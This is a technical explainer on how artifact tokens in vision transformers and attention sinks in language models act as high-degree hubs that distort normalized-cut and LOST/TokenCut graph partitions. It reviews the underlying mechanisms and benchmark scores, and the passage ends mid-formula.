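# Artifact tokens and attention sinks as hubs that distort graph partitions of transformers

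## Tokens as nodes, and how a graph is cut

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into units called tokens and updates a vector for each one, layer by layer. The tokens are word pieces in a language model and small square image patches in a vision transformer. Researchers can treat the tokens as nodes of a graph and weight the edges by the similarity between token vectors or by attention, a weight the network computes between pairs of tokens. They can then cut the graph into parts that are only weakly connected to each other. If the edge weights reflect content, the parts should match the objects in an image or the topics in a text, without any hand labeling.

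The edges of a few tokens do not reflect content. Vision transformers often produce artifact tokens, which are patches, usually in plain background, whose vectors have an abnormally large norm (length) and have lost much of their local content. Language models have attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first in a text, that receive a large share of attention from most other tokens regardless of what the sink tokens mean. Both can become hubs, nodes with far more edge weight than the rest, and a hub can shift a cut away from the object or topic. Researchers still disagree about how much of the observed failure these tokens cause.

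### Tokens, queries and keys

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 word pieces for English and German. Vision transformers apply the same design to images. Cutting an image of H × W pixels into patches of K × K pixels yields N = HW/K² tokens, so a 480 × 480 image with 16-pixel patches becomes 900 tokens. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and a position code added to that vector records where the patch was in the image. The network also receives a class token (CLS), which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information about the whole image.

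Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The feed-forward step handles every token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention. There, three learned linear maps turn each token vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score for how much of j's value should flow into i. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole step as one formula:

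Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range, because the dot product of two random vectors with independent, unit-variance components has variance d. The softmax then works on one row of scores at a time: it exponentiates every entry and divides by the row's total. The result is the attention matrix, with entries

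aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Every row of this matrix sums to one, but the column sums can vary. Suppose each of four tokens puts 0.7 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on each of the other three. The first column then sums to 2.8 and each of the others to 0.4. With N tokens, the column sums average one, but a single column's sum can in principle approach N, so the formula allows nearly all the attention to concentrate on one token.

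Language models that generate text add a mask that sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so a token gives attention only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can therefore receive attention from every token, while the last can receive it only from itself. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own maps and attention matrix. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

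A transformer's tokens can form two kinds of graph. An attention graph uses the entries aᵢⱼ as edge weights and is directed, since the attention from i to j need not equal the attention from j to i. A patch graph compares feature vectors, such as the keys of two patches, with a symmetric measure such as the dot product or the cosine, so it is undirected.

### Degree, volume and the normalized cut

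An undirected weighted graph has a weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of nodes, with wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) defines the degree of a node as the sum of its edge weights, dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, and the volume of a set of nodes, vol(A), as the sum of their degrees. The cut between two sets, cut(A, B), is the total weight of the edges between them. In a directed graph, each node has an outgoing degree and an incoming degree. In an attention graph, the softmax fixes every outgoing degree at one, so only the incoming degree can make a node a hub.

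The obvious way to split a graph is to look for the smallest cut. In practice this tends to slice off a single, weakly attached node, because one node has few edges to lose. In 2000 Shi and Malik, in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, proposed to measure the cut against the volume of each side instead:

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B)

A good split has a value near zero. When a split isolates a single node with no edge to itself, all of that node's edges cross the cut, so the first fraction equals one and the split's value is no longer low.

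Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently for large graphs in general. Shi and Malik got around this by writing the split as a vector y with one entry per node. The entry is 1 for nodes in A and −b for nodes in B, where b = vol(A)/vol(B). Let W be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. Then

Ncut(A, B) = yᵀ(D − W)y / yᵀDy, with Σᵢ dᵢyᵢ = 0

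The numerator equals ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)². Only edges across the cut contribute to this sum, so it equals cut(A, B)·(1 + b)². The denominator is vol(A) + b²·vol(B), which simplifies to vol(A)·(1 + b). Their ratio is cut(A, B)·(1 + b)/vol(A), which is the normalized cut.

The difficulty lies in the demand that y take only two values. Once y may take any real values, the problem becomes ordinary linear algebra, and its solutions are the eigenvectors of

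(D − W)y = λDy

The smallest eigenvalue is zero, and in a connected graph its eigenvector is constant, which puts all nodes on the same side. The condition Σᵢ dᵢyᵢ = 0 rules that vector out. Among the remaining vectors, the one with the second smallest eigenvalue minimizes the ratio. This second eigenvector gives similar values to strongly linked nodes, and thresholding its entries splits the nodes into two groups. Shi and Malik tried several evenly spaced thresholds and kept the one with the lowest Ncut. For k groups, a common method uses the entries of the first k eigenvectors as k coordinates for each node, then groups the nodes with the k-means clustering algorithm.

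The relaxation does not guarantee a partition close to the best one. von Luxburg describes a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing, on which a related method that balances the number of nodes instead of their degrees always cuts lengthwise. The number of edges it cuts grows in proportion to the size of the graph, although cutting two would be enough. She attributes the popularity of the spectral approach mainly to its ease of computation, not to the quality of its solutions. A bad partition of a transformer's tokens therefore doesn't by itself show that the graph is bad.

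Two other facts from her tutorial matter for graphs with odd nodes. If a graph has several disconnected pieces, the eigenvalue zero occurs once for each piece, and the corresponding eigenvectors only mark out the pieces. The normalized cut can also be described using a random walk that steps from i to j with probability wᵢⱼ/dᵢ. In the long run, the walk visits each node in proportion to its degree, and Ncut(A, B) is the chance that a walk in A leaves it in one step plus the chance that a walk in B leaves it. The derivation above needs wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, so an attention graph must be symmetrized, or converted to undirected form, before it can be cut this way, even though the rows of an attention matrix already sum to one, as step probabilities do.

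### LOST and TokenCut

Two algorithms established the standard approach to finding objects with a patch graph. Both take their patch features from the keys of the last attention layer in a vision transformer trained with DINO. Mathilde Caron and colleagues published DINO in 2021 as a method for training vision transformers without labels.

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, called theirs LOST. It runs as follows:

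1. Link two patches with an edge of weight 1 if the dot product of their features is zero or more, and leave them unlinked otherwise.
2. Take the patch with the lowest degree as the seed.
3. Among the 100 patches of lowest degree, add to the seed all those linked to it.
4. Mark every patch whose dot products with the seed patches sum to zero or more.
5. Keep the connected region of marked patches that contains the first seed, and draw the tightest box around it.

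Using only the first seed, without the expansion in step 3, lowered accuracy on the benchmark described below from 61.9% to 38.3% and shrank the boxes to what was probably the most distinctive part of the object.

TokenCut replaces the seed with a normalized cut. In Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery Using Normalized Cut*, the steps are these:

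1. Give the edge between two patches weight 1 if the cosine of their features is at least 0.2, and weight 0.00001 otherwise.
2. Compute the second eigenvector of (D − W)y = λDy.
3. Split the patches at the mean of its entries.
4. Call the side that contains the entry of largest absolute value the foreground.
5. Keep the connected region around that entry and draw the box.

The tiny weight in step 1 keeps the graph connected, so that the second eigenvector describes a cut and not a list of disconnected fragments. Negative similarities cannot be edge weights because the normalized cut assumes weights of zero or more. Using the actual cosine above the threshold instead of 1 made almost no difference (68.9% against 68.8%). Neither edge rule depends on the length of a feature vector, because the sign of a dot product and the cosine both reflect only direction.

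*Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (Siméoni, Zablocki et al., 2023) describes the two constructions as a single graph with two parameters, a similarity threshold and a floor weight. LOST sets both parameters to zero.

LOST and TokenCut also assume that the object is smaller than the background and less connected to the rest of the image. Suppose, as an idealized case, that 180 of 900 patches belong to an object and 720 to the background, every patch resembles all patches of its own group (itself included), and almost no weight runs between the groups. An object patch then has degree 180 and a background patch 720, so LOST's lowest-degree seed falls on the object. The object's volume is 180² and the background's 720², a ratio of 1 to 16. Because Σᵢ dᵢyᵢ must be zero, the second eigenvector is 16 times larger in absolute value on the object, so TokenCut's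 rule also picks the object. With the sizes reversed, both rules would pick the background, a failure predicted in the LOST paper for objects that fill most of the image. Both algorithms therefore use degree as a proxy for background, and a token whose degree is high or low for reasons unrelated to the scene can cause errors in either one.

### CorLoc and the DINO reference scores

The usual metric is CorLoc (correct localization), the percentage of images for which the algorithm predicts a correct box. The algorithm predicts one box per image, and the box is correct if its intersection over union with any true object box is at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The most common test set is VOC07, the 5,011 training and validation images of the 2007 PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge. VOC12 is the larger 2012 edition,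 and COCO20K is a random sample of 19,817 images, which show more crowded scenes.

| Method, on DINO features | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-token attention | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

All three rows use the small DINO model with 16-pixel patches. The first row is a baseline that uses no graph. It keeps the 60% of patches that receive the most attention from the class token and boxes the largest connected region. Its score on VOC07 ranged from 21.6% to 45.8% depending on which of the six heads was used. Before these methods, the best VOC07 result in the same comparison was 54.5%, from an algorithm that searched for repeated patterns across the whole image collection. LOST's 61.9% and TokenCut's 68.8% are now historical reference points, since later methods, some of which add a training stage, have passed 75%.

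The choice of features mattered more than most settings of the algorithms. When Siméoni and colleagues built LOST from values instead of keys, the VOC07 score dropped to 50.5%, and with queries it dropped to 30.8%. They also tried a graph closer to attention itself, which linked two patches when their query–key products in both directions summed to zero or more. Every variant of that graph scored about 30%. The test does not show why, but raw attention scores are evidently much worse than keys for locating objects. TokenCut's cosine threshold, by contrast, hardly affected the result, with values from 0 to 0.3 all scoring between 67.4% and 68.8%.

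A lower normalized cut (Ncut) does not always mean a better box. In their extended *TokenCut* study, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) split the eigenvector at the threshold with the lowest Ncut instead of at the mean, and the VOC07 score fell from 68.8% to 67.3%. On COCO20K, splitting the eigenvector with k-means scored 61.6%, compared with 58.8% for splitting at the mean.

The scores also depend on DINO as much as on the algorithms. With 8-pixel patches, which quadruple the number of nodes, TokenCut's score held at 67.3% while LOST's fell to 55.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to LOST's fixed pool of 100 low-degree patches, which no longer covers a whole object. TokenCut also produced usable graphs from models trained with other label-free methods, scoring 66.2% with MoCo-v3 and 61.5% with MAE. On DeiT, a vision transformer trained with class labels, LOST scored 16.9% and TokenCut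 2.39%.

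## How artifact tokens and attention sinks form

LOST performed poorly on features from DINOv2, the 2023 successor to DINO, although the same features worked well for segmentation and depth estimation. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, looked for the reason and found artifact tokens. In the same year, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named a similar pattern in language models the "attention sink". Later studies found a common sequence in which a feed-forward step in one of the earlier layers gives a few tokens an extreme vector, and attention then concentrates on those tokens.

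### Artifact tokens in DINOv2

At the output of the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. Darcet and colleagues picked the cutoff of 150 by hand from a distribution with two separate peaks, and other models need other cutoffs. The high-norm vectors began to stand apart from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of the training run, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

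Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbors just after the first linear map, before any transformer layer had processed it. Patches that later became artifact tokens resembled their neighbors more than other patches did. Many were in areas of uniform background, where a network can lose the content of one patch without losing much information about the image.

To find out what the long vectors contain, the team trained probes, simple linear models that predict a property from a single token's vector. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the property in an easily readable form.

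| Probe on the largest DINOv2 model | Normal patch | Artifact token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Average distance from true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft type, accuracy (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car model, accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

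Probes predicted a patch's position and pixels less accurately from artifact tokens than from normal ones, but predicted the content of the whole image more accurately. This advantage was small for ImageNet's broad categories and very large for aircraft and cars. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained networks learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. The probes support the claim about storage but don't show that later layers use the stored information.

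### The neurons that create the norms

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the norms to individual neurons. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward step. For each token, it computes an activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that activation, and adds the result to the token's vector.

Jiang and colleagues did most of their analysis on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. They recorded the largest patch norm after every attention and feed-forward step, averaged over 1,000 images. The norm jumped at the feed-forward step of layer 6. The class token's attention to single patches rose sharply only after that step, which suggests that the high norms produce the sinks and not the reverse. Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6, which they named register neurons, were consistently very active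 at the artifact patches. Maps of where these neurons fired matched the maps of high norms almost perfectly.

They then tested whether the neurons cause the artifact tokens. For every register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero at all other patches. The chosen patch then had the high norm and received the class token's attention, while the other patches lost both. They could also arrange the artifact tokens in the shape of a heart. The same edit to randomly selected neurons had little effect.

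Setting the activations of the neurons that place artifact tokens to zero everywhere, instead of moving them, lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The network therefore needs a high-norm token somewhere, although its location matters little. Jiang and colleagues report similar findings for the large DINOv2 model. Their experiments identify the neurons that place the artifact tokens but do not explain why training produces them.

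### Why artifact tokens share a direction

Artifact tokens are also nearly parallel to one another. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, measured them on 500 images with the largest DINOv2 model. The artifact tokens had an average norm of 434, compared with 57.6 for normal patches. The average angle between two artifact tokens in the same image was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees between any two patches. The mean artifact tokens of different images were only 5.5 degrees apart.

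The SINDER explanation starts from a fact of linear algebra. Repeated multiplication by a fixed matrix turns almost any vector toward the matrix's dominant direction, and makes it longer if the matrix stretches that direction by a factor greater than one. A transformer layer is not a matrix, so Wang and colleagues approximated it by one:

1. Treat the image as a single token, so that the only attention weight is 1.
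2. Ignore the rescaling in the normalization steps.
3. Replace the nonlinear part of the feed-forward step with the linear map that fits it best on 100,000 random inputs.

Layer i then turns a vector x into Eᵢx plus a constant, and the matrix for all layers up to i is Gᵢ = EᵢEᵢ₋₁⋯E₀. Its singular value decomposition gives

Gᵢx = Σₖ σₖ (vₖ·x) uₖ

where the numbers σₖ are stretch factors in decreasing order and the vectors uₖ are the output directions. If σ₁ is much larger than the others, the result points along u₁ for almost any x. The direction u₁ depends only on the network's weights, and after layer 20 it lay very close to the measured direction of the artifact tokens. In a separate check, limiting the stretch factors of the network's linear layers reduced the number of high-norm patches.

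This account predicts the direction of artifact tokens well but can't explain which patches become artifacts. The same matrix multiplies every patch, yet only about 2% of patches end up along u₁. Register neurons can explain the difference, because they fire at only some patches. They would also produce a shared direction, since each neuron adds a multiple of the same fixed vector wherever it fires.

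### The first token in language models

In language models, the most common sink is the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined this token in Llama 3 8B in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. From the second layer on, its vector was far longer than those of other tokens because a few entries, called massive activations, were extremely large. Its key and value vectors, however, were much shorter than average.

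The dot product of a query and a key depends on the angle between them as well as their lengths. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key was short, but it still attracted attention because most queries pointed in nearly the same direction as the key.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how a massive activation leads to such a key. A few early feed-forward blocks multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input along certain directions. A token aligned with one of these directions acquires the massive activation. Later layers add to the token's vector without replacing it, so the large entries persist. Before each attention step, the network normalizes the vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. If one of 4,096 entries is 1,000 and the others are around 1, normalization reduces the large entry to about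 64 and the others to about 0.06. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so the key computed from the vector is nearly the same in every text. An attention head can then attend to the token by producing queries that align with that one key.

The first token is a reliable candidate for a sink because the mask lets it attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Gu and colleagues also fed the models a single token repeated many times. In Llama and Mistral models, all the copies have the same vector and develop massive activations, and the attention spreads among them. The share of heads with a first-token sink fell from over 90% to zero. When random tokens replaced natural text, the share stayed at 75% or more, so the sink does not depend on the text's meaning.

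Massive activations may not be the whole cause of attention sinks. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) compared 50 prompts in Qwen3. Massive activations appeared abruptly at layer 6 in all of them, but the sink formed at layer 3 in ten prompts, before the massive activations, and at layer 7 in the other forty. The clearest early sign of a sink was a change, two to three layers before it formed, in how the token vectors as a whole spread across directions. Editing this spread after a layer had computed its attention weakened the sinks in later layers of Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

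### Why sinks exist

The most common explanation concerns the softmax, which forces each token's attention weights to sum to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes the sink as a reservoir for attention that has no relevant target. If the sink's value vector is short, the attention it receives adds almost nothing to the other tokens.

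Gu and colleagues tested whether normalization contributes to attention sinks by training language models with sigmoid attention, which gives each pair of tokens a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to 1. No sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters. This is good evidence that normalization is part of the cause, but it doesn't explain why so many heads have excess attention to assign.

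Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks form because they slow the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention step mixes some information, and after many layers the token vectors can become too similar to distinguish. A change in one token reaches another through paths that pass from token to token, one step per layer, and the attention weights along each path multiply. If most attention goes to the sink, the weights between ordinary tokens are small, and so are their products. The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

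As predicted, attention sinks increased with both training context length and model size. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, split into pieces of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token pieces and far more common in those trained on 2,048-token pieces, although the models reached comparable losses. In the Llama 3.1 family, larger models had stronger sinks.

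In another experiment, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, and the effect spread much further if they had also removed the beginning-of-text token. This result is harder to interpret because removing that token can damage a model in other ways. In their own small models, trained with the token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma may be partly due to running the model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

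The over-mixing theory is compatible with the softmax explanation. Over-mixing explains why heads would stay inactive, and the softmax explains why an inactive head needs a sink. A sigmoid head can stay inactive by giving every token a low weight, so the absence of sinks in Gu's sigmoid models is consistent with both explanations.

*What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) gives a more geometric explanation, in which sinks are reference points that give all tokens a common coordinate system, and the position code determines which tokens become sinks. Many language models use rotary position codes, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The first token has an angle of zero, and Ruscio and colleagues argue that this gives it an advantage. On this account, models with standard rotary codes have one central sink, models with a scaled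 version have several weaker ones, and text encoders such as BERT have one at each end of the text.

This argument has two weaknesses. Rotary embeddings affect an attention score only through the distance between two tokens, so an angle of zero does not by itself favor the first token. GPT2-XL also has a first-token sink in 77% of its heads, although it uses learned position vectors and no rotation. The three patterns may still usefully describe where sinks occur, even if the proposed cause is wrong.

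### How much attention sinks receive

The sink share is the fraction of a token's outgoing attention that goes to the sink. Ruscio and colleagues report that the first token receives 30–40% of attention in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma, and that several tokens each receive 10–15% in Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2. Most other studies instead average the sink share over all tokens in a text and report the percentage of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold.

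Such a percentage also sets a lower limit on the average sink share. If 78.3% of heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention, the average over all heads must exceed 0.783 × 0.8, or about 63%. The last column of the table gives this limit for the figures from Gu and colleagues (threshold 0.3) and from Barbero and colleagues (threshold 0.8).

| Model | Threshold | Heads above it | Average sink share, at least |
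|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.3 | 77.0% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92.5% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 97.5% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99.0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46.0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73.5% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78.3% | 63% |

Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the first token, but the 78.3% they measured is a share of heads, not of attention. In the two larger Llama models, the true average share of attention that goes to the first token is still well above the 30–40% given by Ruscio and colleagues.

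The figure for Qwen2.5 is also doubtful. Yang and Song count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. Qwen2.5 met this criterion, as did Qwen3, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, but a model with several weak sinks of 10–15% each would not meet it.

### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

The same concentration of attention can have very different effects, depending on the sink's value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes do-nothing sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero, from broadcast sinks, which have value vectors of normal length and so add nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them.

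A head that puts almost all its attention on one token can have a negligible output only if that token's value is short. Suppose the sink s receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The other tokens contribute at most εV, so the sink's value vector must satisfy

‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, its output has length at most 0.01, and the other tokens' value vectors have length at most 1, then the sink's value vector can have length at most about 0.06. Barbero and colleagues found a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It reacts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token, which has the shortest value vector of all.

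Broadcast sinks can be identified by the rank of the head's output, the matrix of updates to all tokens. This rank is close to one when every token receives a multiple of the same vector. Fesser and colleagues measured value length and rank for the sinks of the largest DINOv2 model and found two clusters. Sinks in the early and middle layers had values less than a fifth as long as normal, while those in the deeper layers had values of normal length and updates of rank close to one. In both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the main sink was the class token in the early layers and patches in later ones.

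Fesser and colleagues then edited the sinks. Zeroing a do-nothing sink's value changed the final patch vectors very little, but giving the sink an ordinary token's value, or blocking attention to it, disrupted them. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed the final patch vectors substantially. Replacing it with the value of a sink from another image had a much smaller effect, so most of what these heads broadcast is the same for every image.

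### Do artifact tokens hold global image content?

This last result bears on a dispute about the probes. Darcet and colleagues concluded from their probes that artifact tokens contain information about the whole image, and other teams have repeated the finding. Using the large DINOv2 model, Jiang and colleagues reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet from an artifact token, compared with 73.3% from a patch at the center and 85.6% from the class token. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy was higher from artifact tokens than from normal patches, by about 10 percentage points in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M and by 18 points in the largest DINOv2 model.

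Wang and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in *SINDER*. Because artifact tokens from different images were only 5.5 degrees apart, they argued that these tokens contain almost no information about the image. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found the same similarity in CLIP, the image encoder of the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5. They averaged the high-norm tokens within each of 1,000 images, and the cosine similarity between these averages was always above 0.99. Removing these tokens before they reached the language model barely changed LLaVA's average benchmark score, which was 52.8 without them and 52.7 with them.

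Tokens with nearly identical directions can still carry image content. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 2 × 434 × sin(2.75°), or about 42. That is more than 70% of the norm of a normal patch in the same model. A linear probe can ignore the large part that all images share and use the remainder, and the probe results show that this remainder identifies the image's content. The pruning test shows only that LLaVA can do without the tokens, which would also be true if other patches contained the same information.

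The two sides are therefore measuring different things. Artifact tokens contain image content, but it is a small part of an otherwise constant vector. The edits by Fesser and colleagues indicate that other patches receive mostly the constant part. Their test measured only the effect on patches, so the class token might still use the image content.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose that high-norm tokens contain texture and background structure instead of global content. They analyzed layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model and counted the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms as outliers. Neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found artifact tokens in that model, so the result probably describes ordinary patches with slightly higher norms.

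### Which vision transformers have artifact tokens

Darcet and colleagues saw artifact tokens in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, but not in the original DINO, which they described as the exception among vision transformers. Within the DINOv2 family, size appeared to determine whether a model had them. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested these claims on a wider range of models and found that size alone doesn't predict whether artifact tokens appear. The small and base versions of DINOv2 had none, but DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, which are also small, had clear high-norm tokens. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

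They also found that a high norm and high attention do not always occur together. In the largest DINOv2 model, the maps of norms and of class-token attention looked almost the same. In the large model, one size down, some patches received very high attention without an unusual norm. Such a patch is an attention sink but not an artifact token, and a norm-based test would miss it.

The study's numbers need careful reading because it counts the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers in every model, even in models without a separate high-norm group. One such model is the small DINOv2, where classification accuracy was almost equal for outliers and normal patches (57.0% and 55.6%). Outliers also lost position information less consistently across models than they gained global content. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe identified the exact positions of outliers slightly more often than those of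 normal patches (8.2% against 6.8%), although both figures were very low. Pixel reconstruction was much less accurate for that model's outliers than for its normal patches.

High-norm tokens behave differently in hierarchical vision transformers, which limit attention to local windows or reduce the resolution in stages. In Swin, these tokens formed clusters that matched meaningful parts of the image. In PVT-b2, a probe correctly identified the position of every high-norm token, but these tokens were worse than normal patches for classification. A high norm in these networks therefore doesn't mean that a token has lost its local content.

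The original DINO had no artifact tokens in either study. The LOST and TokenCut reference scores come from the small DINO model, so artifact tokens cannot explain the errors behind those scores.

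## Which graphs turn these tokens into hubs

A token's degree depends on both the token and the rule for the edge weights, so the same artifact token can be a hub in one graph and almost isolated in another. In a patch graph, some edge rules use only the direction of the token's vector relative to the other patches, while others also use the vector's length.

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. An image has 900 patches, of which 180 are on an object, 699 are in the background and 21 are artifact tokens, a share close to the 2.37% that Darcet and colleagues measured. Ordinary patches have norm 1 and artifact tokens have norm 7.5, about the ratio in the SINDER measurements. The cosine is 0.6 between two object patches or two background patches, −0.1 between an object patch and a background patch, 1 between two artifact tokens, and 0.1 between an artifact token and an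 ordinary patch. The table gives the resulting degrees, counting each patch's edge to itself.

| Edge weight | Object patch | Background patch | Artifact token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the cosine is at least 0.2 (TokenCut) | 180 | 699 | 21 |
| 1 if the dot product is at least 0 (LOST) | 201 | 720 | 900 |
| 1 if the dot product is at least 0.2 (LOST with a bias) | 201 | 720 | 900 |
| The dot product itself, with negative values set to 0 | 124 | 436 | 1,841 |

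### Cosine similarity

In TokenCut's graph, the degree of patch i is

dᵢ = nᵢ + ε(N − nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of patches whose cosine with patch i reaches the threshold, and ε is the floor weight of 0.00001. The cosine divides out the norm, so only an artifact token's direction counts. Because artifact tokens are nearly parallel, they all link to one another. The rest of their degree depends on the angle between their shared direction and the ordinary patches. In the example, that cosine of 0.1 is below the threshold, so the 21 tokens form an isolated cluster.

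If the cosine were 0.25, a threshold of 0.2 would link each artifact token to every patch, giving it a degree of 900. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would isolate the tokens again. Thresholds vary between studies. Wang and colleagues used 0.2 for DINO, and *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) uses 0.3 for all its models. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the successor to DINOv2, reports searching over thresholds because feature distributions differ between models. In the SINDER study, the average angle between patches was 72.8 degrees, a cosine of about 0.3, so a small change in the threshold near this value could add or remove many edges.

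Capping each edge weight at 1 also limits the degree to N. In the example, an artifact token linked to all 900 patches has 4.5 times the degree of an object patch but only 1.25 times that of a background patch. An isolated artifact token has about 1/33 the degree of a background patch. A thresholded graph can therefore isolate an artifact token far more strongly than it can turn one into a hub.

Cosine similarity divides out the norm but still isn't a neutral measure of content. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* that the cosine weighs every direction equally, so the few directions in which patches differ most decide which patches look alike. This can distort a graph even when it has no artifact tokens.

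### The sign of a dot product, and the added bias

In LOST's original rule, the degree of patch i is the number of patches j for which fᵢ·fⱼ ≥ 0, where fᵢ is the feature vector of patch i. The dot product equals ‖fᵢ‖‖fⱼ‖cos θᵢⱼ, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two vectors, so the degree is the number of patches whose feature vectors lie within 90 degrees of fᵢ. An artifact token with a cosine of 0.1 to all ordinary patches links to the whole image, while one with a cosine of −0.1 links only to other artifact tokens.

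Length matters in a later step of LOST, which marks a patch if its dot products with all the seeds sum to zero or more. A seed that is 7.5 times longer than the others contributes 7.5 times as much to this sum as an ordinary seed pointing the same way. An artifact token among the seeds could therefore distort the predicted object even though its length did not affect its degree.

When Darcet and colleagues applied LOST to newer models, they also changed the edge rule. They added a constant, or bias, to the Gram matrix, which is the matrix of all dot products between patch features, because features from different models may be conditioned differently. Jiang and colleagues did the same. With a bias b, two patches link if fᵢ·fⱼ + b ≥ 0, which is equivalent to

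cos θᵢⱼ ≥ −b / (‖fᵢ‖‖fⱼ‖)

The required cosine now depends on the norms. With b = −0.2 and the norms from the example, two ordinary patches link if their cosine is at least 0.2. The threshold is 0.027 for an ordinary patch and an artifact token, and 0.004 for two artifact tokens. For ordinary patches this rule is the same as TokenCut's threshold, but it gives the artifact token a degree of 900 instead of 21.

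A positive bias has the opposite effect, so extra length makes it harder for a token to gain edges. With b = +0.2, two ordinary patches can link at a cosine as low as −0.2, but an ordinary patch and an artifact token need at least −0.027. For very long vectors, the required cosine approaches zero, as in the original rule.

The bias complicates comparisons between LOST scores. Norms don't affect the edges in the graph used for DINO's 61.9%, but they do in the graphs used for the later DINOv2 scores. Jiang and colleagues also reported each model's best result across keys, queries and values from each of the last four layers, so two of their scores can differ because of the chosen features as well as the model.

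### Raw dot products

If the dot product itself is the edge weight, the norm multiplies the whole degree:

dᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖ · Σⱼ ‖fⱼ‖ max(0, cos θᵢⱼ)

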